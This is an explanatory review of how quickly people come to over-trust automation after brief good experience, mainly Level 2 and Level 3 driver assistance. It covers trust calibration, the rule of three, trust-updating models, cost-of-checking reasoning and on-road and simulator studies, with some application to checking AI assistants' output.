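# How quickly users come to over-trust AI after brief favourable experience

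## Driver assistance, trust and supervision: the basic ideas

Over-trust is trusting an automated system beyond what it can do. It matters most when a person must watch the system and step in if it fails, because someone who trusts it too much may stop watching. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first encountered the problem in cockpits, on ships and in process plants. The best measurements now come from cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver supervises.

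A driver might own a car with driver assistance for a week and find that it holds its lane and keeps its distance on every commute. On the first day the driver's hands hover near the wheel, but by the end of the week the driver looks down at a phone for a few seconds at a time. The driver may have learned something true about the car, or may have become more confident than a week of ordinary traffic can justify. Which is the case depends on how rare the car's failures are.

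Driving is a good setting for studying over-trust because there is a record of how drivers supervise the system. Cabin cameras film the driver, eye trackers estimate where the driver is looking many times a second, and the car logs its speed, its steering and whether the system was on. If poor supervision leads to a crash, investigators reconstruct the last seconds before it. People who check an AI assistant's answers or let an AI agent run code for them supervise a machine in much the same sense, but usually nobody records what they looked at and skipped.

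### What the car leaves to the driver

The car industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for supervision.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed together, and the person in the driver's seat is still driving. The wording in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces SAE's chart, is blunt: "You must constantly supervise these support features." Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all belong here, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies. BlueCruise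 has a hands-free mode, but the driver must still watch for hazards, as NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.)

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the person is not driving while the feature is on and may do something else, but must take the wheel when the car issues a takeover request. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road-safety regulator, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". In its summary of Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over.

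Level 2 and Level 3 cars demand different abilities from drivers. A Level 3 car has to recognise its own limit and announce it, so the uncertainty is how well someone absorbed in a film can start driving again. A Level 2 car may sound a warning but is not guaranteed to. If it steers towards a parked lorry while its dashboard indicators look normal, only a driver who is already watching the road will notice. An experiment that times people's responses to takeover requests therefore reveals little about whether they would notice an unannounced failure.

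Few people can currently buy a car with Level 3 automation. BMW is dropping it from the 7 Series for lack of demand (heise online, *Autonomous Driving*, February 2026). The option worked only on motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes has paused its version (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). Volkswagen has begun tests in China and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

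Level 2 systems have come to feel like a higher level of automation. Some Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, yet it remains a Level 2 system. Advertising can reinforce this impression. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts Musk's promotion of the system for older people with Tesla's fine print, which requires the 93-year-old in the company's own advertisement to watch the road. The Department for Transport believes that labels such as "Level 2+", which are not part of SAE's scale, add to confusion over who is responsible.

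### Why watching a good system is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the Level 2 driver's problem decades before Level 2 cars existed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

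Both jobs get harder as the automation improves. Manual skill fades without practice, but operators take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the system's current state, which plant operators used to get by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who must act within seconds has very little information to act on.

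Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, which test how long people can keep looking for rare signals. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers can make operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

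The half-hour figure should not be applied to cars, since a busy motorway offers far more to look at than a steady dial. But Bainbridge's claim that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably "for a long period" does apply. Bainbridge did not say how long that period is. If a few minutes or days are enough, drivers will stop monitoring the system effectively almost as soon as they get the car.

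### Trust, reliance, monitoring, complacency and bias

Trust, reliance and complacency can occur separately, though in ordinary speech people treat them as one thing when they describe the driver with the phone. A good deal of confusion in the research comes from treating one as evidence of another.

Trust is a belief that the system will do its job when the outcome is uncertain, such as a driver's expectation that the car will take the next bend properly. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the source of the field's most common definition, calls it an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the driver does, such as switching the system on and resting both hands in the lap. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention,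 and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A driver may trust the car but steer by hand because the trip is too short to bother with the buttons. An exhausted driver may rely on a system he or she barely trusts.

Monitoring means watching the system and its surroundings closely enough to notice a failure and step in, for instance by checking the traffic ahead and whether the car is keeping to its lane. Complacency means monitoring less than one should because the system has been working well. A driver who watches the road throughout Monday's drive but reads whole messages by Friday, in the same car on the same route, is plausibly complacent. A missed hazard does not prove complacency on its own, since careful drivers miss things too. A driver is complacent only if they looked less often than the failure rate and the stakes warranted.

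Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver who is watching the road may see cones closing the lane, notice that the car is not slowing, and defer to the car by concluding that there is no need to brake. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper on AI advice, uses the term in this sense, for people who defer to a system's output despite contrary evidence. When a driver misses a hazard because no alarm sounded, complacency and automation bias overlap, and an observer may be unable to tell which caused the miss.

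### Calibration

Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches the system's capability, which may mean less trust. They plot capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, which leads people to misuse the system. People whose trust falls below it distrust the system, and this leads them to leave it switched off when it would be useful.

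Trust that is near the diagonal on average is not enough, so Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different degrees of capability. A driver who trusts a car that errs once a day about as much as one that errs once a month has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular function and moment. Without it, a driver who is right about the car in general can be dangerously wrong about it at roadworks. A driver with high specificity trusts the speed control more than the steering, and trusts both less when rain hides the lane markings.

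Lee and See also write that trust may be based on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. After a week of driving with the system, a driver who never read the manual has little besides its performance to base trust on.

The graph is hard to use in research because questionnaires measure trust as a score, while a car's reliability is measured in failures per thousand kilometres, and there is no way to convert one into the other. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by researchers from BMW and six universities, acknowledges that in practice calibration is more a matter of assessment than of objective measurement. A trust score of six out of seven does not by itself show over-trust. Researchers can argue indirectly that people over-trust a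 system, by showing that trust rose while the car stayed the same, or that people trust a weak system as much as a strong one.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a second review titled *Trust in automation*, asked why trust varies so much between people and occasions. They reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation. Situational trust shifts with circumstances such as fog, heavy traffic or how confident the driver feels that day. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system. Some of it forms before the first drive, from advertisements, friends and the manual, and the rest develops with use. Brief good experience affects the part that develops with use, so a researcher who measures trust only after a week of driving cannot tell how much of it the week produced.

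*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that situational and learned trust are hard to separate, because people learn from one situation after another. It proposes a simpler distinction between the expectations a driver starts with and the adjustment that follows. It also argues that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations, not by hours or kilometres. Five commutes along the same dry motorway are close to one situation repeated five times. The adjustment also depends on the driver paying attention, because a driver busy with a phone does not see the small errors that would have lowered trust.

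### What researchers measure, and what they miss

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust. On the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is reliable. The answers are only what people are willing to report, not a measure of what they do at the wheel, and one overall score cannot show whether a driver trusts the system more on an open motorway than at a junction.

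Researchers use cameras or eye trackers to measure the share of time a driver's eyes are off the road. This is a good first indicator of monitoring, but it doesn't show how that time is divided. A driver who looks away for 12 seconds in a minute scores 20%, whether in twelve one-second glances or two six-second glances. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres during each short glance and 180 metres during each long one, so researchers also report the length of single glances. Neither measure shows when the driver looks away, and three seconds is riskier at the back of a queue than on an empty straight road. Both also miss a driver who faces forward but is thinking about something else.

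Sensors in the steering wheel can detect whether the driver's hands are on it. Ensar Becic, a human-performance specialist at the NTSB, said at a hearing that steering-wheel torque is "a poor surrogate measure" of monitoring (*Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*, The Christian Science Monitor). A driver can have a hand on the wheel while looking at a screen. In a car with a hands-free mode, a driver whose hands are off the wheel may simply be using the system as instructed.

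Researchers measure reaction time from a specific event. After a takeover request, it runs from the warning to the driver's first steering or braking. When the system fails without warning, researchers must decide when the problem became visible, and their choice changes the result. A fast response can also be wrong, and an average over drivers who responded leaves out those who never did. Drivers are also less surprised after the first event, so each participant gives at most one clean measurement.

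Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing that distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of two seconds. The lowest value during an event shows how close the car came to crashing. The measure assumes that the speeds of the car and the obstacle stay constant, and it is of no use when the car drifts out of its lane. It also depends on the car's brakes and the layout of the scene as well as the driver's alertness.

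### Where the evidence comes from

In a driving simulator, researchers can stage the same failure at the same second for every participant, including failures that would kill someone on a real road. But participants know that they can't be hurt and that someone is watching. Failures that might take months to occur in ordinary driving also have to fit into a session. Test tracks add a real car and real motion, usually with soft dummy obstacles, but the setting is still artificial and an engineer often sits in the next seat.

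In field trials, researchers study drivers in instrumented cars on public roads, sometimes for weeks. In naturalistic trials, the drivers decide when to use the system. The Department for Transport wants more naturalistic trials, along with longer studies of how people adapt. Field trials are the best source of evidence on everyday monitoring, but they provide poor evidence on how drivers respond to failures, because researchers cannot stage a dangerous fault in live traffic and must wait for real ones. Owners who switch a system on may also differ from those who leave it off.

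Crash investigations have linked over-reliance on driver assistance to real crashes. The NTSB attributed a driver's lack of response in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, to distraction, probably by a phone game, and to over-reliance on Tesla's Autopilot. In a BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, the NTSB's probable cause included likely phone use stemming from over-reliance, but also alcohol, and the driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Investigators cannot say how that driver would have behaved sober. Crash files also leave out drivers who looked at their phones and got home safely, so they cannot show how common over-reliance is or how soon it sets in. Investigators also depend on the data the car stored, and in 2026 the NTSB called for crash-data recording requirements.

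## What a short run of good experience can prove

A driver whose car has steered itself well for a week has good evidence that it doesn't fail every few trips. But a week of driving provides almost no evidence about failures that happen once in thousands of miles, which are the ones a Level 2 driver is there to catch.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of one success is 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less probable a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They find the failure rate at which a clean run of this length would happen only one time in twenty, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

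(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They state the rule for n above 30.

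After 50 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%, so the user still can't rule out that the system fails once in every 17 uses.

For a car, miles can stand in for uses. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes a month-long trial in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a little over 12,000 miles on Tesla's Autopilot, or about 860 miles each. A driver who saw no failure in 860 miles could rule out failure rates above 3/860, or one failure per 287 miles, which is under five hours of driving at 65 mph.

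The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence, so it is a poor guess at the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as too pessimistic, a problem that compounds when someone multiplies several such bounds together. An eighteenth-century formula of Laplace's gives a lower figure. It first treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after n clean uses it puts the chance of failure on the next use at 1/(n + 2). For 50 uses that is 1.9%, about a third of the bound. But the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and few people who buy a car think it as likely to fail on nine trips in ten as on one in a hundred.

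### The same run from the user's side

The calculation can also start from a known failure rate and estimate how many users will see no failures. If a system fails on average once in 500 uses, about 90% of users will get through their first 50 uses without a failure, because (499/500)⁵⁰ is about 0.90.

| True failure rate | Users who see no failure in 50 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 36% |
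| 1 in 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 99% |

In the bottom two rows, one system is ten times as dangerous as the other, yet a clean run is almost as likely with the more dangerous one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after 50 clean uses, put the chance of having the safer one at 52%, only slightly above the 50% they started with.

A thousand such users of the 1-in-500 system would meet about 100 failures in their 50,000 uses, so a manufacturer who collects the logs can estimate the failure rate quite well. A single user probably can't estimate it from personal experience, and asking a friend doesn't help much, because the friend has probably seen no failures either.

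### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent trial. Miles driven are not independent, because failures cluster where the lane markings have worn away or the sun is low. Someone who commutes for 860 miles meets many of the same situations repeatedly, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 860, and the true upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the rule gives for 860 trials.

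The rule also holds only if the failure rate stays the same. A driver who turns onto a country road after 860 clean motorway miles has driven no country miles, so n is zero and the rule gives no bound for that road. A software update raises the same difficulty. In a second IIHS trial, the Volvos received two updates during three years of data collection, and one of them changed how the cars kept to their lane. Clean miles on the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and the driver can't know how alike they are. An update may well improve the system, but part of the count still has to restart.

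A third assumption is that the user would have noticed a failure. An attentive driver notices when a car drifts out of its lane, but a reader may never find out that an AI assistant got a date wrong in a summary. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this into a simulation in which each user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Only checking reveals whether the answer was right, and unchecked use gives a noisier signal that leans towards optimism. This is a plausible assumption of the simulation, not a finding. A user who has accepted 50 answers and checked ten of them has only ten trials. If all ten were right, the upper bound on the error rate is 26%, though the user may assume the 6% bound that 50 correct answers would support.

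### Trust as a running tally

People don't do this arithmetic in their heads. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a formal model of what they do instead. It represents a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, α and β. Roughly, α is the accumulated weight of good experience and β the accumulated weight of bad. The model's prediction of the person's trust rating is the average of the curve:

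trust = α / (α + β)

After each success, α grows by a fixed amount, the success weight. After each failure, β grows by the failure weight. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before the first use. Both weights and both starting values differ from person to person.

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang use a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. Suppose a user with those weights starts at α = 60 and β = 40, for a trust of 0.60, then sees three successes, a failure and another success.

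| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Success | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Success | 120 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Success | 140 | 90 | 0.61 |

The first success adds almost twice as much trust as the third, because each new event is a smaller share of the total. The failure then removes more trust than all three successes added, and the user needs eight successes in a row to get back to 0.75. A later failure does much less damage. If the same user had seen 50 successes before the first failure, trust would have fallen only from 0.96 to 0.92.

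If the system's reliability stays constant at r, trust eventually settles at

(r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With equal weights, this value is r. With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, and a system that works 90% of the time, it is 0.78. Someone who weights failures more heavily than successes therefore ends up, on this scale, below the system's actual reliability. But the heavier weight gives no protection against over-trust until a failure occurs, and most users of a system that fails once in 500 uses will not see a failure early on.

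Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats in the images they took, with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. The model received a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, along with the drones' record of hits and errors and the patterns of the other 38 people. It then predicted the ratings in between.

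The model's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had simplified both to use only the drones' performance, which may have made them less accurate. The model fit better when it received the person's own ratings more often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th trial.

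For most people, the failure weight was indeed larger than the success weight, and the starting values leaned towards trust. Most people's ratings fluctuated early on and then steadied, as the model requires. Among those whose ratings did not, Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung up and down throughout, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants reported very low trust almost the whole time.

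These are good results for a model with four numbers per person, but the drones erred on 10% to 30% of trials, so nobody in the experiment was like a driver who has yet to see a failure. Guo and Yang also list assumptions that don't fit real use well, including that each outcome is plainly a success or a failure and that the person learns of it at once. The model also doesn't account for stakes, so a missed threat adds the same weight to β whether it would have caused a minute's delay or a death.

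### When checking less is a mistake

Stakes have to come in somewhere, because a person who checks a good system less often may be behaving quite sensibly. Checking takes time and attention. It is worth doing when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

check when (probability of failure) × (loss if nobody catches it) > (cost of checking)

Suppose an AI assistant drafts tables, each of which takes one minute to check, and a missed error takes two hours to fix. Checking every table saves time overall only if more than 1 in 120 contains an error. If the assistant errs once in 500 tables, each check takes 60 seconds and saves about 14 on average, so the user should stop checking. If a missed error takes two working days to fix, the user should check every table, even at the same error rate.

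The simple rule slightly overstates the value of checking because it assumes that a check catches every error and that corrections take no time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) drops both assumptions. In its cost formula, a check catches only some errors, deeper checks take more effort, and a worker who finds an error must redo the task. If the one-minute check catches 80% of errors and redoing the table takes 20 minutes, each caught error saves 100 minutes instead of 120, and the break-even error rate rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 80.

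*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should check an assistant's output, rather than whether to check it. The best checking time falls as the error rate the worker believes in falls, and reaches zero below a certain threshold. Under the model's main assumptions, each tenfold fall in the believed rate shortens the check by the same number of minutes, but this pattern breaks down if longer checking finds errors at a different pace than assumed. Because the decision depends on the believed rate, a worker with an excellent assistant and a worker who merely thinks the assistant is excellent will both speed up. A manager who only times them will be pleased with both, even though the second worker lets more errors through.

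A short trial leaves a wide range of error rates that a user could reasonably believe. After 50 clean tables, the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 6% and Laplace's formula gives 1.9%, both well above the break-even rate of 1 in 120. A user who relied on Laplace's formula would check about 120 clean tables before stopping, and one who relied on the rule of three would check 360. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using the 95% bound in a decision like this, because caution at that step can backfire later. It recommends using everything known about the system, including from before the trial, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision. That seems right, and it means the answer will often depend more on other people's data than on the user's own 50 tables.

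For drivers, the possible loss is far larger relative to the benefit. Suppose a failure that nobody is watching for leads to a crash costing $100,000, which is modest for a serious crash, and that the driver values a minute of freed attention, or a mile at 60 mph, at 50 cents. Looking away is then worthwhile only if such failures occur less than once in 200,000 miles. To establish that by the rule of three, the driver would need 600,000 miles without one, which would take 58 years at 860 miles a month. Even by Laplace's formula, it would take about 19 years. No private owner can justify looking away from personal experience, and the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else on the road.

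### Complacent compared with what?

The cost-of-checking rule gives a standard, and in 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without one. Experimenters had been inferring complacency from missed faults. But an operator with several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule of looks has gaps. If that schedule gives one dial a glance each minute, and a fault shows on it for 20 seconds, an operator who follows the schedule perfectly will miss the fault two times in three. To establish complacency, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less. Otherwise, calling the operator complacent just blames them for missing a signal, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", according to a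 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

Critics have largely won agreement that inferring complacency from errors is circular. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, accept that it is somewhat circular, because the errors are part of what complacency is supposed to explain. The two sides still disagree about what to do next.

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated a standard for monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, using a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In their model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with consistently reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But those people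 improved with time, whereas complacency should have made them worse, so the shortfall was probably not complacency. The model's fixed pattern also seems to conflict with the cost-of-checking rule, under which a more reliable system needs fewer looks. Whether a calculated rate is really optimal depends on the costs the modeller assumes.

Other researchers directly measure how much operators look at the automated display. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked at the display less than operators who caught them. This avoids the circularity, but it compares operators with each other, not with an optimal amount of looking. The operators who caught the failures may have been looking at the display too much and neglecting their other work.

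*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They accept that shifting attention to the manual tasks may be rational if the automation is reliable. The shift can still delay or prevent the discovery of a fault. On this view, researchers can study where operators direct their attention, and with what results, without first deciding whether the operators are to blame.

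Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, would drop the label and ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) make a similar distinction for driver assistance, describing over-trust partly by how many chances the driver has had to observe the system, and over-reliance partly by the expected benefit and the time left to intervene. The distinction is useful in practice because better information might correct a driver's mistaken estimate of the failure rate, but will do little to change the behaviour of one who knows the rate and reads the message anyway.

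Some cases don't need an exact optimum. In May 2015 a gang of railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back from a job along a line that was open to trains. They had walked back the same way safely earlier that day and assumed they could do it again after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. One clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Any realistic chance of meeting a train, multiplied by the loss of a life, outweighs the trouble of having the line closed.

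## How fast trust rises over the first minutes, drives and weeks

Fifteen minutes of automated driving can raise trust a great deal. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) took 30 people who had never driven a Level 3 car onto a German motorway in a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot, the first mass-produced Level 3 system approved for German roads. The system worked only up to 60 km/h, away from roadworks and with another vehicle in front. Participants switched it on about five times on average, for a little over three minutes each time.

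Their average trust rose from 4.84 before the drive to 6.12 after it on the seven-point Trust in Automation scale. Mistrust, measured by separate items on the scale, fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The effect size for trust was d = 1.13, which matches the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. An effect above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

The first rating was partly a guess, since participants knew the system mainly from a two-minute video. A quarter of an hour of competent driving then gave them evidence to judge it by. But nobody rated the car twice without the drive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the drive from that of answering the same questions again with a researcher in the car. Participants were also probably keener on technology than drivers in general. Even so, nine of the 30 said they couldn't turn away from the driving because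 they felt they had to watch the system.

*On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022) found no such jump. Its 30 participants drove a Toyota Corolla for about an hour on Dutch roads, partly by hand and partly with its Level 2 support. On a common scale from 0 to 100, average trust in the Mercedes rose from 64 to 85. Trust in the Toyota went from 66 to 72 among the 12 people new to such systems, and from 62 to 61 among the 18 who had used them before. Neither Toyota change was statistically significant, though with only 12 newcomers the study could easily have missed a modest rise. The comparison between the cars is rough because the two teams may have scored the questionnaire differently.

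The Toyota's automation was less capable. Its steering support could not keep the car in its lane without help, and the system and driver steered against each other about three times a minute. Participants tended to disagree that the automation had always acted appropriately. But those who had more of these conflicts did not trust the car less afterwards, so the conflicts may not explain why trust stayed flat. Stapel and colleagues suggest that an hour was too short to change trust, or that nothing happened in that hour to warrant a change. The Mercedes drivers changed their ratings in less time, which favours the second explanation.

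A short exposure can also lower trust. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people who each had four runs of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. In every run, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, sometimes without a warning. Trust in driving automation was lower at the end of the session than at the start.

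### Repeated drives

Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make the same half-hour commute in a Nottingham driving simulator on five consecutive days (*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*). A Level 3 system drove for about 20 minutes of each trip. Trust ratings were already high on the first day, rose during the week and were highest on the fifth day, even though bad weather on the fourth day had forced an emergency handover with 10 seconds' notice instead of the usual 60.

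The drivers' activities in their free time hardly changed. More than 80% used their phones during automation on both the first and last days, and up to a quarter read something on paper. Their reliance was close to its maximum from the start, while their trust ratings could still rise. The researchers had asked participants to imagine what they would do in such a car, so they brought their phones and books, which probably encouraged them to start using them right away.

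The best-known learning curve comes from *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), which studied adaptive cruise control on real roads. This is a simpler system that manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. Fifteen people who had never used it read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high point after the fifth drive, when they had driven 185 km in 3.5 hours, and did not decline afterwards.

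The curve followed the power law of learning, a pattern that psychologists know from people practising a skill. In its simplest form, trust after n drives is

trust = a × nᵇ

where a is trust after the first drive and b sets how fast it grows. Every doubling of n then multiplies trust by the same factor, 2ᵇ. Suppose the second drive raises trust by 10%, from 4.0 to 4.4. The next 10% takes two more drives, and the one after that takes four, so drives five to eight together add about as much as the second drive did alone.

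A power curve gets flatter but never flat, so the fifth drive is roughly where further changes became hard to see. Fifteen drivers are too few to fix that point precisely. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023), an account of trials at Jaguar Land Rover, describes six people who took 24 four-minute trips in a driverless pod over three days. Their trust also rose steeply at first, but it was still rising slowly at the end.

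Trust can appear to rise more gradually over a longer period. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars to people who had never used such systems, and they commuted in them for six to eight weeks. Among the 20 who completed all four surveys, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.25 at the start, 3.45 after two weeks, 3.50 after four and 3.75 at the end. The effect size for this trend is about 0.55, half the Mercedes figure, which was calculated in the same way.

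That doesn't mean that trust grows more slowly in daily use. Before taking the cars home, the commuters had training and a set of test drives with a researcher, and only then filled in the first survey. If trust jumps on the first drive, the survey came too late to record it. The Mercedes experiment ended with the drive, so it didn't measure how trust changed afterwards.

### More trips, more time or different events

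It isn't obvious whether trust rises with the number of drives or with the total time spent in the vehicle. Proctor tested this with 40 passengers in the pod, which travelled at no more than 6 mph round a test site. Half took eight four-minute trips and half took four eight-minute trips, so everyone rode for 32 minutes. The people who took the shorter trips reported higher trust, and Proctor concludes that the number of trips matters more than their length.

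The evidence for this is thin. Passengers rated their trust after every trip, so the short-trip group also answered the questionnaire twice as often, and the scale's developers had told the team that it was not meant for repeated use. Proctor describes the short-trip group's trust as consistently higher but gives no statistical test of the difference. If that group's trust was already higher after the first trip, the number of trips can't be the explanation, and the two groups of 20 may have differed from the start.

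According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where the reviewers work, a 2025 review by Nkusi and colleagues found that the sequence and perceived quality of use shape trust, but duration alone does not. The Mercedes and Toyota results fit this well, because the shorter drive produced the larger change.

In another pair of Proctor's trials, two groups of 25 people took nine four-minute trips each. On one trip, the pod drove at what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 cm short and lost power. One group had this failure on the first trip and the other on the fifth. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The group with the late failure was back above its earlier level within two trips, while the group with the early failure needed about seven to regain the trust it had reported before the first ride. After nine trips, both groups reported the same level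 of trust.

Guo and Yang's running tally of successes and failures correctly predicts the final level of trust. It only adds up good and bad experiences, so eight good trips and one bad one lead to the same trust in any order. But it gets the recovery wrong. With the earlier example values (20 for a success, 50 for a failure, and a starting trust of 0.60), it predicts that the group with the late failure would need nine good trips to regain its previous trust, and the group with the early failure only four. Proctor's explanation is that people had learned from four good trips what the pod could do, so they took the failure for a glitch. The tally can't represent that, because it gives a failure the same weight whatever came before it.

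Sequence clearly affected how trust changed from trip to trip, but in this trial it made no difference by the ninth. The pod was slow and the site was controlled, so a failure at motorway speed might affect trust for longer. Other experimenters, including Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) in *The More You Know*, have tracked trust through takeovers and malfunctions in more detail.

### What sets the starting point

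The Mercedes drivers rated their trust in the car at 4.84 out of seven before it had driven them. A starting score like this partly reflects a person's disposition to trust machines. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that disposition and initial trust had a stable influence on the trust that drivers reported in two simulator experiments. But a person who readily trusts machines doesn't necessarily end up trusting a particular car the most.

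Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, asked 70 students in a Level 3 simulator to rate their trust every 25 seconds. A clustering algorithm sorted the students into 31 "believers", 23 "oscillators" and 16 "disbelievers", the last two groups being similar to Guo and Yang's. The oscillators arrived with the strongest disposition to trust, 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.53 for the believers. But the believers trusted the car more during the drives, at 0.69 against 0.61, because the oscillators' trust swung in response to recent events. The disbelievers were lowest on both measures. Some of this sorting may reflect the car's performance, which the algorithm took into account, since one version of the car missed half of the hazards and another raised false alarms.

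Prior information is easier to change than disposition. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which also covers the ten-drive study of cruise control, describes a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. All of them used the same cruise control system. One group of 17 had read a correct description of it, another an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third an over-critical description that listed problems the system didn't have.

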